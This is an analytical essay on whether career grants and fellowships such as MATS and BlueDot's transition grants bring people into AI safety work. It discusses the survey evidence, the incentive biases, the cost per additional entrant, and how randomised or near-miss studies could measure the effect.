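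Someone who does not mind risk should take the gamble for €2 only if they are more than 83% sure it is a good one. For €10, being 17% sure is enough. A higher payment therefore makes it reasonable to accept on weaker evidence, without any self-deception.

Raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased participation by just under 15 percentage points when the list had 25 sums, and by more than 45 points when it had 100. Higher payments therefore had a larger effect when it was harder to find out whether the gamble was worth taking. They also drew in more of the people who found checking difficult. This change in who took part disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment without letting people gather information.

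People with the lowest scores on a cognitive test were 7.8 percentage points more likely than those with the highest scores to accept a gamble and be disappointed, and 8.8 points more likely to refuse a gamble they should have taken. Similarly, some undecided career changers could leave good jobs for work that doesn't suit them, while others could stay in their jobs when they could have done well in AI safety.

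Marginal Revolution's *Incentives change how we think* (2015), a post on an economics blog, describes an earlier paper by Ambuehl that is more directly relevant to persuasion. On the blog's interpretation, people see new information about a transaction more favourably when they have a financial incentive to enter it. Someone living on an AI safety grant might similarly give too much weight to an encouraging conversation and too little to a failed project.

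Unlike the laboratory payments, a career grant can also help the recipient learn more before deciding. Joanna may need the money to try the work at all. Without it, her shrinking savings would put pressure on her decision too, and she might return to software before she had learned much. The risk of bias is smaller if the funder pays her to investigate and treats a decision to return to software as a success.

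BlueDot's rule on returning unspent money also applies when a grantee's circumstances change. Suppose Joanna has a $30,000 grant for ten months and decides after three that AI safety does not suit her. If she has to return the remaining $21,000 immediately, she will have to live on her savings while she looks for work, whereas she could keep spending $3,000 a month by telling BlueDot that she is still unsure. If BlueDot let her keep three months of living costs when she told it she was stopping, this would cost $9,000 and BlueDot would still recover $12,000.

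### Encouraging people to leave good jobs

Someone who receives a grant may also take it as a sign that an experienced funder expects them to succeed, when the funder may only have decided that a 20% chance of success is worth paying for. That can be a sensible use of a donor's money but a bad risk for a person who cannot get their old job back.

Some participants in selective programmes have had doubts of this kind. One MATS alumnus thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job. Another found the programme slightly negative overall and came away feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether it was better to know. Most of the comments MATS published were much more positive. A few complaints don't show how often people regret the move, especially since fewer than half of the alumni answered the survey.

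Funders can reduce this risk by stating the odds as they see them. In an award letter, the assessors could tell Joanna that they consider her plan worth testing but think she will probably return to software. They could also suggest that she ask for unpaid leave before resigning. If she still wants to go ahead, rejecting her for her own good would take away a choice that is hers to make.

Requiring applicants to have taken recent action also helps, because people who have tried a project in the evenings know more about the work they would be leaving their jobs for. This may keep some applicants from making a mistake, but evening work is harder for parents, so the requirement may also exclude people who would have been excellent.

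### Depending on a few funders

Grantees can become dependent on the people who fund them. A researcher who will need another grant in six months may avoid criticising a funder's favourite research, or choose projects that its staff already like. In 2023, a Long-Term Future Fund manager recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner's research despite disagreeing strongly with the directions it had taken. The manager saw Turner's better-than-expected results as a reason to support him. Grantmakers can therefore fund research they disagree with, but a new researcher cannot be sure that they will.

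More money does not solve this by itself. Dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, but most of that money depends on a few advisers because there are too few grantmakers. Applicants to a Coefficient Giving call for proposals may be funded by its main partner or by more than 20 other philanthropists. This protects grantees if one donor runs out of money, but it protects them less against a mistaken assessment, because the same staff recommend the grants.

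Insecure funding can also drive people out of research, even when more money is coming. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) followed the staff of American university laboratories funded by the National Institutes of Health. They examined only grants that the agency eventually renewed. More than a fifth of these had a gap of over 30 days before the new funding began.

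In laboratories with one such grant, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US, an increase of about 40%. About half of these people appear to have left the country. Among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. The researchers found no such effect among professors or in laboratories with several of these grants.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. People seem to have started leaving when the money stopped, without waiting to see how long the gap would last. One laboratory head recalled a technician who had taken another job before the funding arrived. The effect on AI safety grantees could be larger or smaller, because they have no university salary to fall back on but may find other work more easily than junior biologists.

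These results support giving longer grants to people who have already proved themselves and deciding early about renewal. They also help explain why one MATS alumnus found short grants too stressful to continue. A funder that wants to keep first grants short could promise two more months of living costs to anyone whose grant it does not renew. For Joanna, that would cost $6,000, and she would know about the promise before she resigned.

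### Grants that lead to capabilities work

Some grantees may use their new skills to make AI systems more powerful instead of safer, because training in machine learning is useful for both and AI companies can pay more than most non-profits. MATS's survey found few alumni in capabilities work, but alumni on safety teams at major AI companies generally described their work as alignment, and some of them also selected capabilities.

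Grants could fail to do any good overall even if they lead only a few people into capabilities work. Suppose 100 grants bring 30 additional people into safety and three additional people into capabilities. If each capabilities worker does ten times as much harm as each safety worker does good, the harm cancels the benefit. Someone who thinks faster AI development is extremely dangerous may find that ratio plausible.

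The risk depends on what the recipient learns. A physicist who spends six months learning machine learning gains skills that an AI company can use for safety or capabilities work. A senior engineer who already builds AI systems gains little new technical ability from studying safety, and may leave capabilities work as a result. Grants for lawyers and policy specialists carry much less of this risk.

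Funders could ask applicants which jobs they would refuse, but people can change their minds, and a written promise would be hard to enforce. Supporting grantees while they look for suitable work may help more. A newly trained researcher whose money has run out has a strong reason to take the first well-paid AI job available, whatever they intended when they applied.

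## What is known about the effect on entry into AI safety

Helen's and Omar's chances of entering AI safety, with and without a grant, were invented, and funders have little evidence for better estimates. Most of that evidence comes from people who received support and later described how it affected them.

### Three effects on entry

Funding can bring someone into AI safety who would otherwise have stayed out, or help them start sooner or better prepared. Suppose Joanna receives a grant and starts an AI safety job in June. If she would otherwise have stayed in ordinary software, the field gains all her AI safety work. If she would have started the same job in December, it gains about six months of her work. If she would have started in June anyway, but with less practice, it gains only the improvement in her work.

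A survey in 2028 would find Joanna working in AI safety in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a funder needs to know what she would have done without the money. It can follow similar people who did not receive a grant, or ask her to guess, which is the method behind nearly all the published evidence.

### What MATS alumni did next

MATS's 2024 survey covered programmes from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of the 72 alumni who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has harmful aims). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

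The 46% response rate makes the 78% figure very uncertain. If none of the roughly 85 people who did not reply were working on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%.

Independent research is also a weak sign that someone has settled in the field, because some of these researchers may have been living on another grant and might have left when it ended. The 49% who had jobs or internships is a more conservative measure of entry, though internships are also temporary.

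About 39 of the 72 had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% (at most 25 people) had accepted an offer. Only 8% thought MATS had contributed nothing to their progress. The most common benefit was skills, mentioned by 49%, while 38% mentioned something on their record that employers could recognise.

MATS also found that 68% of respondents had published alignment research since starting the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum that does not require peer review. MATS reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This probably means 78% of those who had published, or about 38 people, because 78% of all 72 respondents would be more people than had published anything.

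The result is also hard to interpret because it combines "possibly" with "probably". If most people chose "possibly", they were not claiming much. Smaller groups thought that MATS had brought their publication forward by one to six months (14%) or by more than six months (10%), or had made it much better (8%). These answers separate the three effects, but for papers and posts rather than careers.

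One alumnus, asked about MATS's negative effects, wrote that they probably would not have gone into technical research without the programme and were unsure whether the change of career was for the better. A funder would count this person as an additional entrant.

In the survey, 1.4% of respondents, or one person, worked on AI capabilities. Two others who chose that category answered too late for the main analysis, and including them would raise the share to 4.1%. MATS published all three people's job descriptions. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Another worked there on both pretraining and alignment, and the third helped start-ups that aimed to improve AI safety. Because these numbers are so small, the survey is poor evidence about how often the training leads to capabilities work.

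More recent figures are similar. In its call for applicants for summer 2026, MATS reported that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In another announcement of the same programme, MATS limited both figures to alumni who had graduated before 2025, which excludes all 98 fellows from summer 2025, many of whom had had little time to find work. MATS was using the figures to attract applicants, and they do not show how many of these alumni would have entered the field without the programme.

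MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, so the results are an upper limit on the programme's effect. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysis also gives figures on where alumni work, but they are unusable because its table and text contradict each other.

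That list of benefits does not include money. This is only weak evidence that the stipend was unimportant, because the question was about what people gained from attending, and the main purpose of a stipend is to let them attend.

### Why a fellowship's results do not isolate the stipend

MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might otherwise have done that winter and let them choose more than one answer. 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment.

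The first group was already moving into the field, so the fellowship probably made them better prepared or more productive. The second group could include people who entered the field because of the fellowship. But someone who would otherwise have spent one winter at a technology company might still have entered AI safety the following year, so 21% is not an estimate of how many people MATS brought in.

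Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that its fellows should be compared with junior researchers who get funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. He also says that many of the people MATS rejects are already very proficient, and that some have done AI safety research. If he is right, much of what MATS adds comes from mentoring and contacts, and many of its fellows would have tried to enter the field anyway. Kidd was defending his own programme, but the comparison is sensible because both groups are funded.

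Besides a stipend, MATS fellows receive housing, computing resources, a mentor and colleagues. When a fellow later gets a job, the stipend or any of this other support could be the reason.

Even a perfect comparison between fellows and similar people who missed a place would measure only the effect of the fellowship as a whole, and that effect can't be divided neatly between its parts. Suppose Omar would enter the field only if he had both a mentor and enough money for rent. Taking away either would keep him out, so adding up the separate effects of the stipend and the mentor would count his entry twice. A programme can still ask how many people it would lose if it paid $1,000 less, which is more useful for setting a stipend.

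MATS has changed its stipend several times, but the mentors, applicants and job market also changed, so comparing cohorts does not show how the stipend affected entry into AI safety. The alumni survey gives only a rough idea of who needed the money. One alumnus particularly valued two months of work without having to think about food or logistics. Another thought they would have been less committed to an AI safety career without the community they found at MATS.

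### What career surveys show about money

Another way to look for the effect of money is to ask people already in the field how they got there. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked this of 217 people, who mostly worked on or were interested in improving the long-term future. Some worked on AI and others on different problems. Eli Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation only, and that most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good.

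The respondents were therefore mostly people who had succeeded on this path, and the survey captured very little about people who had left it or who might have started under different conditions. Rose also thinks most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018. Career grants for AI safety began around the end of that period, so the survey could not have recorded much of their effect.

The respondents listed anything that had increased the good they expected to do, relative to siblings or classmates of similar ability and background. They then chose the four most important items. Among the items that fitted Open Philanthropy's categories, organisations received about 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, written works 15%, and groups and discussion forums 10%.

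Money was not a separate category. A respondent helped by a grant might have credited the organisation that made it or the adviser who suggested applying, or might have listed only the research it paid for. According to Open Philanthropy, 62% of the 867 items people chose were outside these categories. They included a supportive family, which may be partly a financial advantage.

The answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy itself came 13th or 15th when respondents named influences without prompting, but first or second when they judged a list of 34 possible influences. Its staff advised readers to mostly ignore the high ranking, because respondents may have given it credit for funding other organisations on the list. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy would see who wrote each answer, and some may have hoped for a grant.

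People were also somewhat inconsistent about other influences. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named an organisation, work or forum as one of their most important influences, then chose a different one instead when they saw the list. If people find it this hard to rank influences they experienced, they will find it even harder to judge what would have happened without a grant.

Open Philanthropy also asked the survey's respondents for advice on attracting people very similar to themselves. It received 126 answers, which were so varied that no single intervention stood out. This is some evidence against the idea that money is all that keeps most suitable people out. But all the respondents had become involved somehow, and people who couldn't afford to would have been better placed to answer.

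Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey of 329 people was similar. Asya Bergal published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The table shows how many people, unprompted, listed each item among their four most important influences.

| Influence | People | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
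| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI and reasoning | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| FTX's philanthropic fund | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

At most 21 people named either of the two funders in this table, and some of those who named Open Philanthropy may have meant a job there or advice from its staff. The Long-Term Future Fund is not in Bergal's longer list of common answers, even though that list includes influences that only five people named.

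On the other hand, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The funding therefore seems to have affected many careers indirectly, by paying for a student group or a conference. This supports spending on field-building in general, but it is not evidence that paying people's living costs has the same effect.

Bergal acknowledges that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of work, and that knowing who ran the survey may have prompted people to think of programmes that organisation funded. The answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so they are too old to show the effect of BlueDot's grants or of today's much larger fellowships.

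Of the nine people whose career stories Bergal collected, only Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo named grants for his own living costs and research among the main influences. He had worried about whether AI safety work was financially responsible and would give him a stable career, and the grants made these worries seem small. He was also encouraged that somebody thought he was "good enough to bet some money on".

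Most of the nine became interested at school or university, when they had no salary to give up. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, almost took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street after his degree. He decided that he was being too cautious and spent a year on AI safety internships instead. A conversation with an adviser at 80,000 Hours had helped him see that he could explore the field before committing to it. Nanda does not mention a grant in his account, but his decision might have been very different if he had been 40 with a mortgage.

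The surveys are better at showing what makes people interested in AI safety than what allows them to act on that interest. A student group might persuade two students that the field matters when only one of them can afford to enter it. A later survey of people in the field will record the group's influence on that student and miss the other.

### Accounts from individual grantees

Coefficient Giving has published four recipients' accounts of what career grants changed for them, and two people in Bergal's post describe similar grants.

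| Recipient | What the grant changed, by their account or the funder's | Most likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bryce Cai | He would otherwise have entered several months later | Sooner |
| Julian Hazell | He would probably have entered eventually, but the grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster | Sooner and better prepared |
| Cecil Abungu, second grant | He would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD | Better prepared |
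| Alexandra Souly | She could leave her job and study without financial uncertainty | Unclear |
| Robi Rahman | He could build technical skills without financial strain | Unclear |
| Marius Hobbhahn | It removed his worries about money and stability | Unclear |

None of these people is on record as saying they would have stayed out of the field without the grant, even though a funder has a strong incentive to publish accounts that show its grants made a large difference. The accounts are better evidence that grants bring people in sooner than that they bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out.

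But these accounts could also understate the number of additional entrants. Someone with a successful career in AI safety may find it hard to imagine having given up, or may not want to suggest that their commitment depended on money. The accounts also cover few of the people who received funding. If Coefficient Giving's grants to individuals had averaged $60,000, it would have made about 110 of them between 2022 and 2024 alone, and a handful of chosen accounts cannot show what happened to most of the recipients.

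Souly later co-wrote StrongREJECT, a widely used test of how easily people can get around a model's safeguards, and then spent two years testing models at the UK AI Security Institute. This is a good outcome, but the effect of her grant depends on what she would have done without it. The grant was an exceptionally good use of money if she would otherwise have stayed at Microsoft, and still useful, but much less so, if she would have saved for another year and then taken the same master's degree.

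BlueDot lists the number and value of its Career Transition Grants, but not what recipients did afterwards. The scheme began only in 2026, so it would be early to judge most recipients' outcomes. BlueDot could learn more by recording, before each decision, its estimate of the applicant's chance of entering AI safety with a grant and without one. After two years, it could check the with-grant estimates against what grantees did and the without-grant estimates against what rejected applicants did.

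Several supporters can also claim the same success. Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence, but his Long-Term Future Fund grants and the philanthropic money that later started Apollo may have been just as necessary. If three funders each spend $50,000 on someone who needed all three, each may report one additional entrant for $50,000, even though the total cost was $150,000.

Training programmes also have this problem, because some people attend more than one, and each programme can include them in its results when they get jobs. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, another research programme. A second had improved their machine-learning skills after MATS at ARENA, a technical training course, and thought that MATS would have been more useful if they had done ARENA first.

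Common definitions would help. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a call for proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers, many of them in areas such as global health. The funder received 474 applications and found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored their outcomes. It is considering a project to set clearer standards.

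Coefficient Giving judged the career-advice programmes by how many moves into high-impact careers they could bring about for their budget. Suppose two programmes each spend $1 million, and 50 participants in each change career, 10 of them because of the programme. If one programme counts all 50 and the other counts only the 10, they will report costs of $20,000 and $100,000 per career change. A funder that compared these figures without checking how they were calculated would favour the less careful programme.

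### What an additional entrant costs

If a grant makes someone more likely to enter the field, the average cost of each additional entrant is:

cost per additional entrant = average grant / (chance of entering with the grant − chance without it)

BlueDot's average grant is about $63,000. The chances in the table are assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

| Chance without a grant | Chance with a grant | Grants per additional entrant | Cost per additional entrant |
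|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 2 | $126,000 |
| 40% | 60% | 5 | $315,000 |
| 70% | 80% | 10 | $630,000 |
| 55% | 60% | 20 | $1,260,000 |

In three of the four rows, 60% of grantees enter the field, so a funder that looked only at its own grantees could not tell those three rows apart. In each case, it might report a cost of $105,000 per entrant. The cost per additional entrant could be slightly higher than that or twelve times as high, depending on how many grantees would have entered anyway.

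BlueDot's rule on returning unspent money reduces these costs. If BlueDot eventually recovers a quarter of what it awards, the cost in the second row falls from $315,000 to about $236,000. Staff time spent on applications and check-ins adds to the cost. An additional entrant may also take a job that somebody else would have got, so the cost of an additional worker in the field is probably higher.

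This calculation leaves out people whom a grant helps to enter sooner or better prepared. Under the assumptions in the second row, 100 grants cost $6.3 million, 20 of the recipients are additional entrants, and 40 would have entered anyway. Suppose everyone who enters stays for five years, and the grant lets those 40 start six months sooner and do 10% more useful work.

| Effect | Calculation | Years of work gained |
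|---|---|---|
| Additional entrants | 20 people × 5 years | 100 |
| Entering sooner | 40 people × 0.5 years | 20 |
| Entering better prepared | 40 people × 5 years × 10% | 20 |

The grants then cost $45,000 for each extra year of work, or $63,000 if the funder counts only additional entrants. Employers would still have to pay these people's salaries. If all 60 would have entered anyway but benefited from the grant in the same way, the field would gain 60 years of work at $105,000 each. Grants could therefore do some good even if they brought in nobody new, but at more than twice the cost per extra year of work.

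Entering sooner matters relatively more if people have only a short time to contribute. One reader of Bergal's post expected that perhaps half of those starting on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If new entrants could do useful work for only two years instead of five, the total gain would fall from 140 years to 68, and the share from people entering sooner would rise from 14% to 29%.

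Another participant in that discussion had often seen people, including some university students, start useful work within a year of getting involved. The reader who raised the concern accepted that it applied much less to policy and communications. A funder that expects AI to improve very quickly might therefore prefer grants for experienced people who could contribute within months over grants for long study.

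### A study that could measure the effect

A funder could measure these effects by holding a lottery among borderline applicants. It would fund the strongest applications and reject the weakest as usual, then choose at random from those its assessors could not confidently place in either group. It would tell everyone about the lottery before they applied. The funder would follow winners and losers for three years and compare how many in each group were doing paid AI safety work.

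Checking on both groups several times would help separate the three effects. If 60% of winners and 40% of losers were working in the field after a year, the grants might have brought in new people or only made some enter sooner. If the losers caught up by the third year, the effect was mostly on timing, but if the gap remained, the grants probably brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Experienced researchers could rate work from both groups, without knowing who had received a grant, to find out whether winners were better prepared.

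The number of people the study needs depends on the size of the effect. If p₀ is the chance of entering without a grant and p₁ is the chance with one, the approximate number in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

With the figure 7.85, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. Each group needs about 95 people to detect a rise from 40% to 60%, and about 385 to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. Fewer than 20 people in each group could be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 60%.

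Some losers will find money elsewhere, which makes the grants look less effective. If a quarter of them do, and they then have the same 60% chance of entering the field as the winners, the losers' overall chance rises from 40% to 45%. The study then needs about 170 people in each group. If the researchers lose track of 15% of participants, they need 200 in each, or 400 altogether.

At BlueDot's average grant size, 200 grants would cost $12.6 million. Most of this would not be extra spending, because the funder would have supported many of these people anyway. Finding enough suitable applicants is a bigger obstacle. BlueDot made only 84 of these grants between spring and mid-November 2026, and not all of them would have gone to borderline applicants. To reach 200, it would probably have to run the lottery jointly with Coefficient Giving or continue it for several years.

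BlueDot's Rapid Grants would be quicker and cheaper to study because they are smaller and far more numerous. But a grant of a few thousand dollars probably has a smaller effect on whether someone enters the field, so the study would need more people to detect it.

Researchers may be able to find out what happened to rejected applicants by looking up where they work. These applicants have little reason to answer a survey from a funder that turned them down. MATS began looking up its alumni this way after its 2024 survey, and noted that the information is usually public. Researchers would need to search equally hard for funded and rejected applicants, and people in government would be harder to find than those at research organisations.

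The funder would use a lottery only where its assessors could not tell which applicants deserved the money more, and many of these applicants would receive nothing under the usual process. This weakens the objection that a lottery denies money to people who deserve it. Winners of an open lottery would know that they had been lucky, so they would get the money without the encouragement that comes with being chosen on merit. Hobbhahn valued his grants partly because somebody had judged him worth supporting. The study might therefore find a smaller effect than an ordinary grant would have.

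A near-miss comparison would not need a lottery because it uses decisions that programmes have already made. Researchers could compare the 63 people on MATS's waiting list for summer 2026 with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers. With groups of this size, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points or more. Combining four programmes would reduce this to about 12 points, though adjusting for differences in rank would require more people.

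Each mentor ranks applicants separately, so researchers would have to compare people who applied to the same mentor. They should also not compare fellows with all rejected applicants, because some of those rejected differ from fellows in far more than luck. MATS analysed its own selection process and found that applicants in the lowest part of the final stage almost never got onto a mentor's list.

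Many people who miss a place also apply again. In MATS's data for summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some of the comparison group would therefore become fellows later, which would make the programme's effect look smaller. Researchers should still keep these people in the comparison group, because removing them would leave out some of its most determined and able members.

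The waiting list could also help to separate the effect of money from the effect of mentoring. Once MATS had filled its places, a funder could offer $15,000, but no mentor, to a randomly chosen half of the people still waiting. They would be in almost exactly the position Kidd described, with funding and the hope of finding a mentor. If each of MATS's three programmes a year left 63 people on the waiting list, two years would provide 378 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. The grants would cost $2.8 million.
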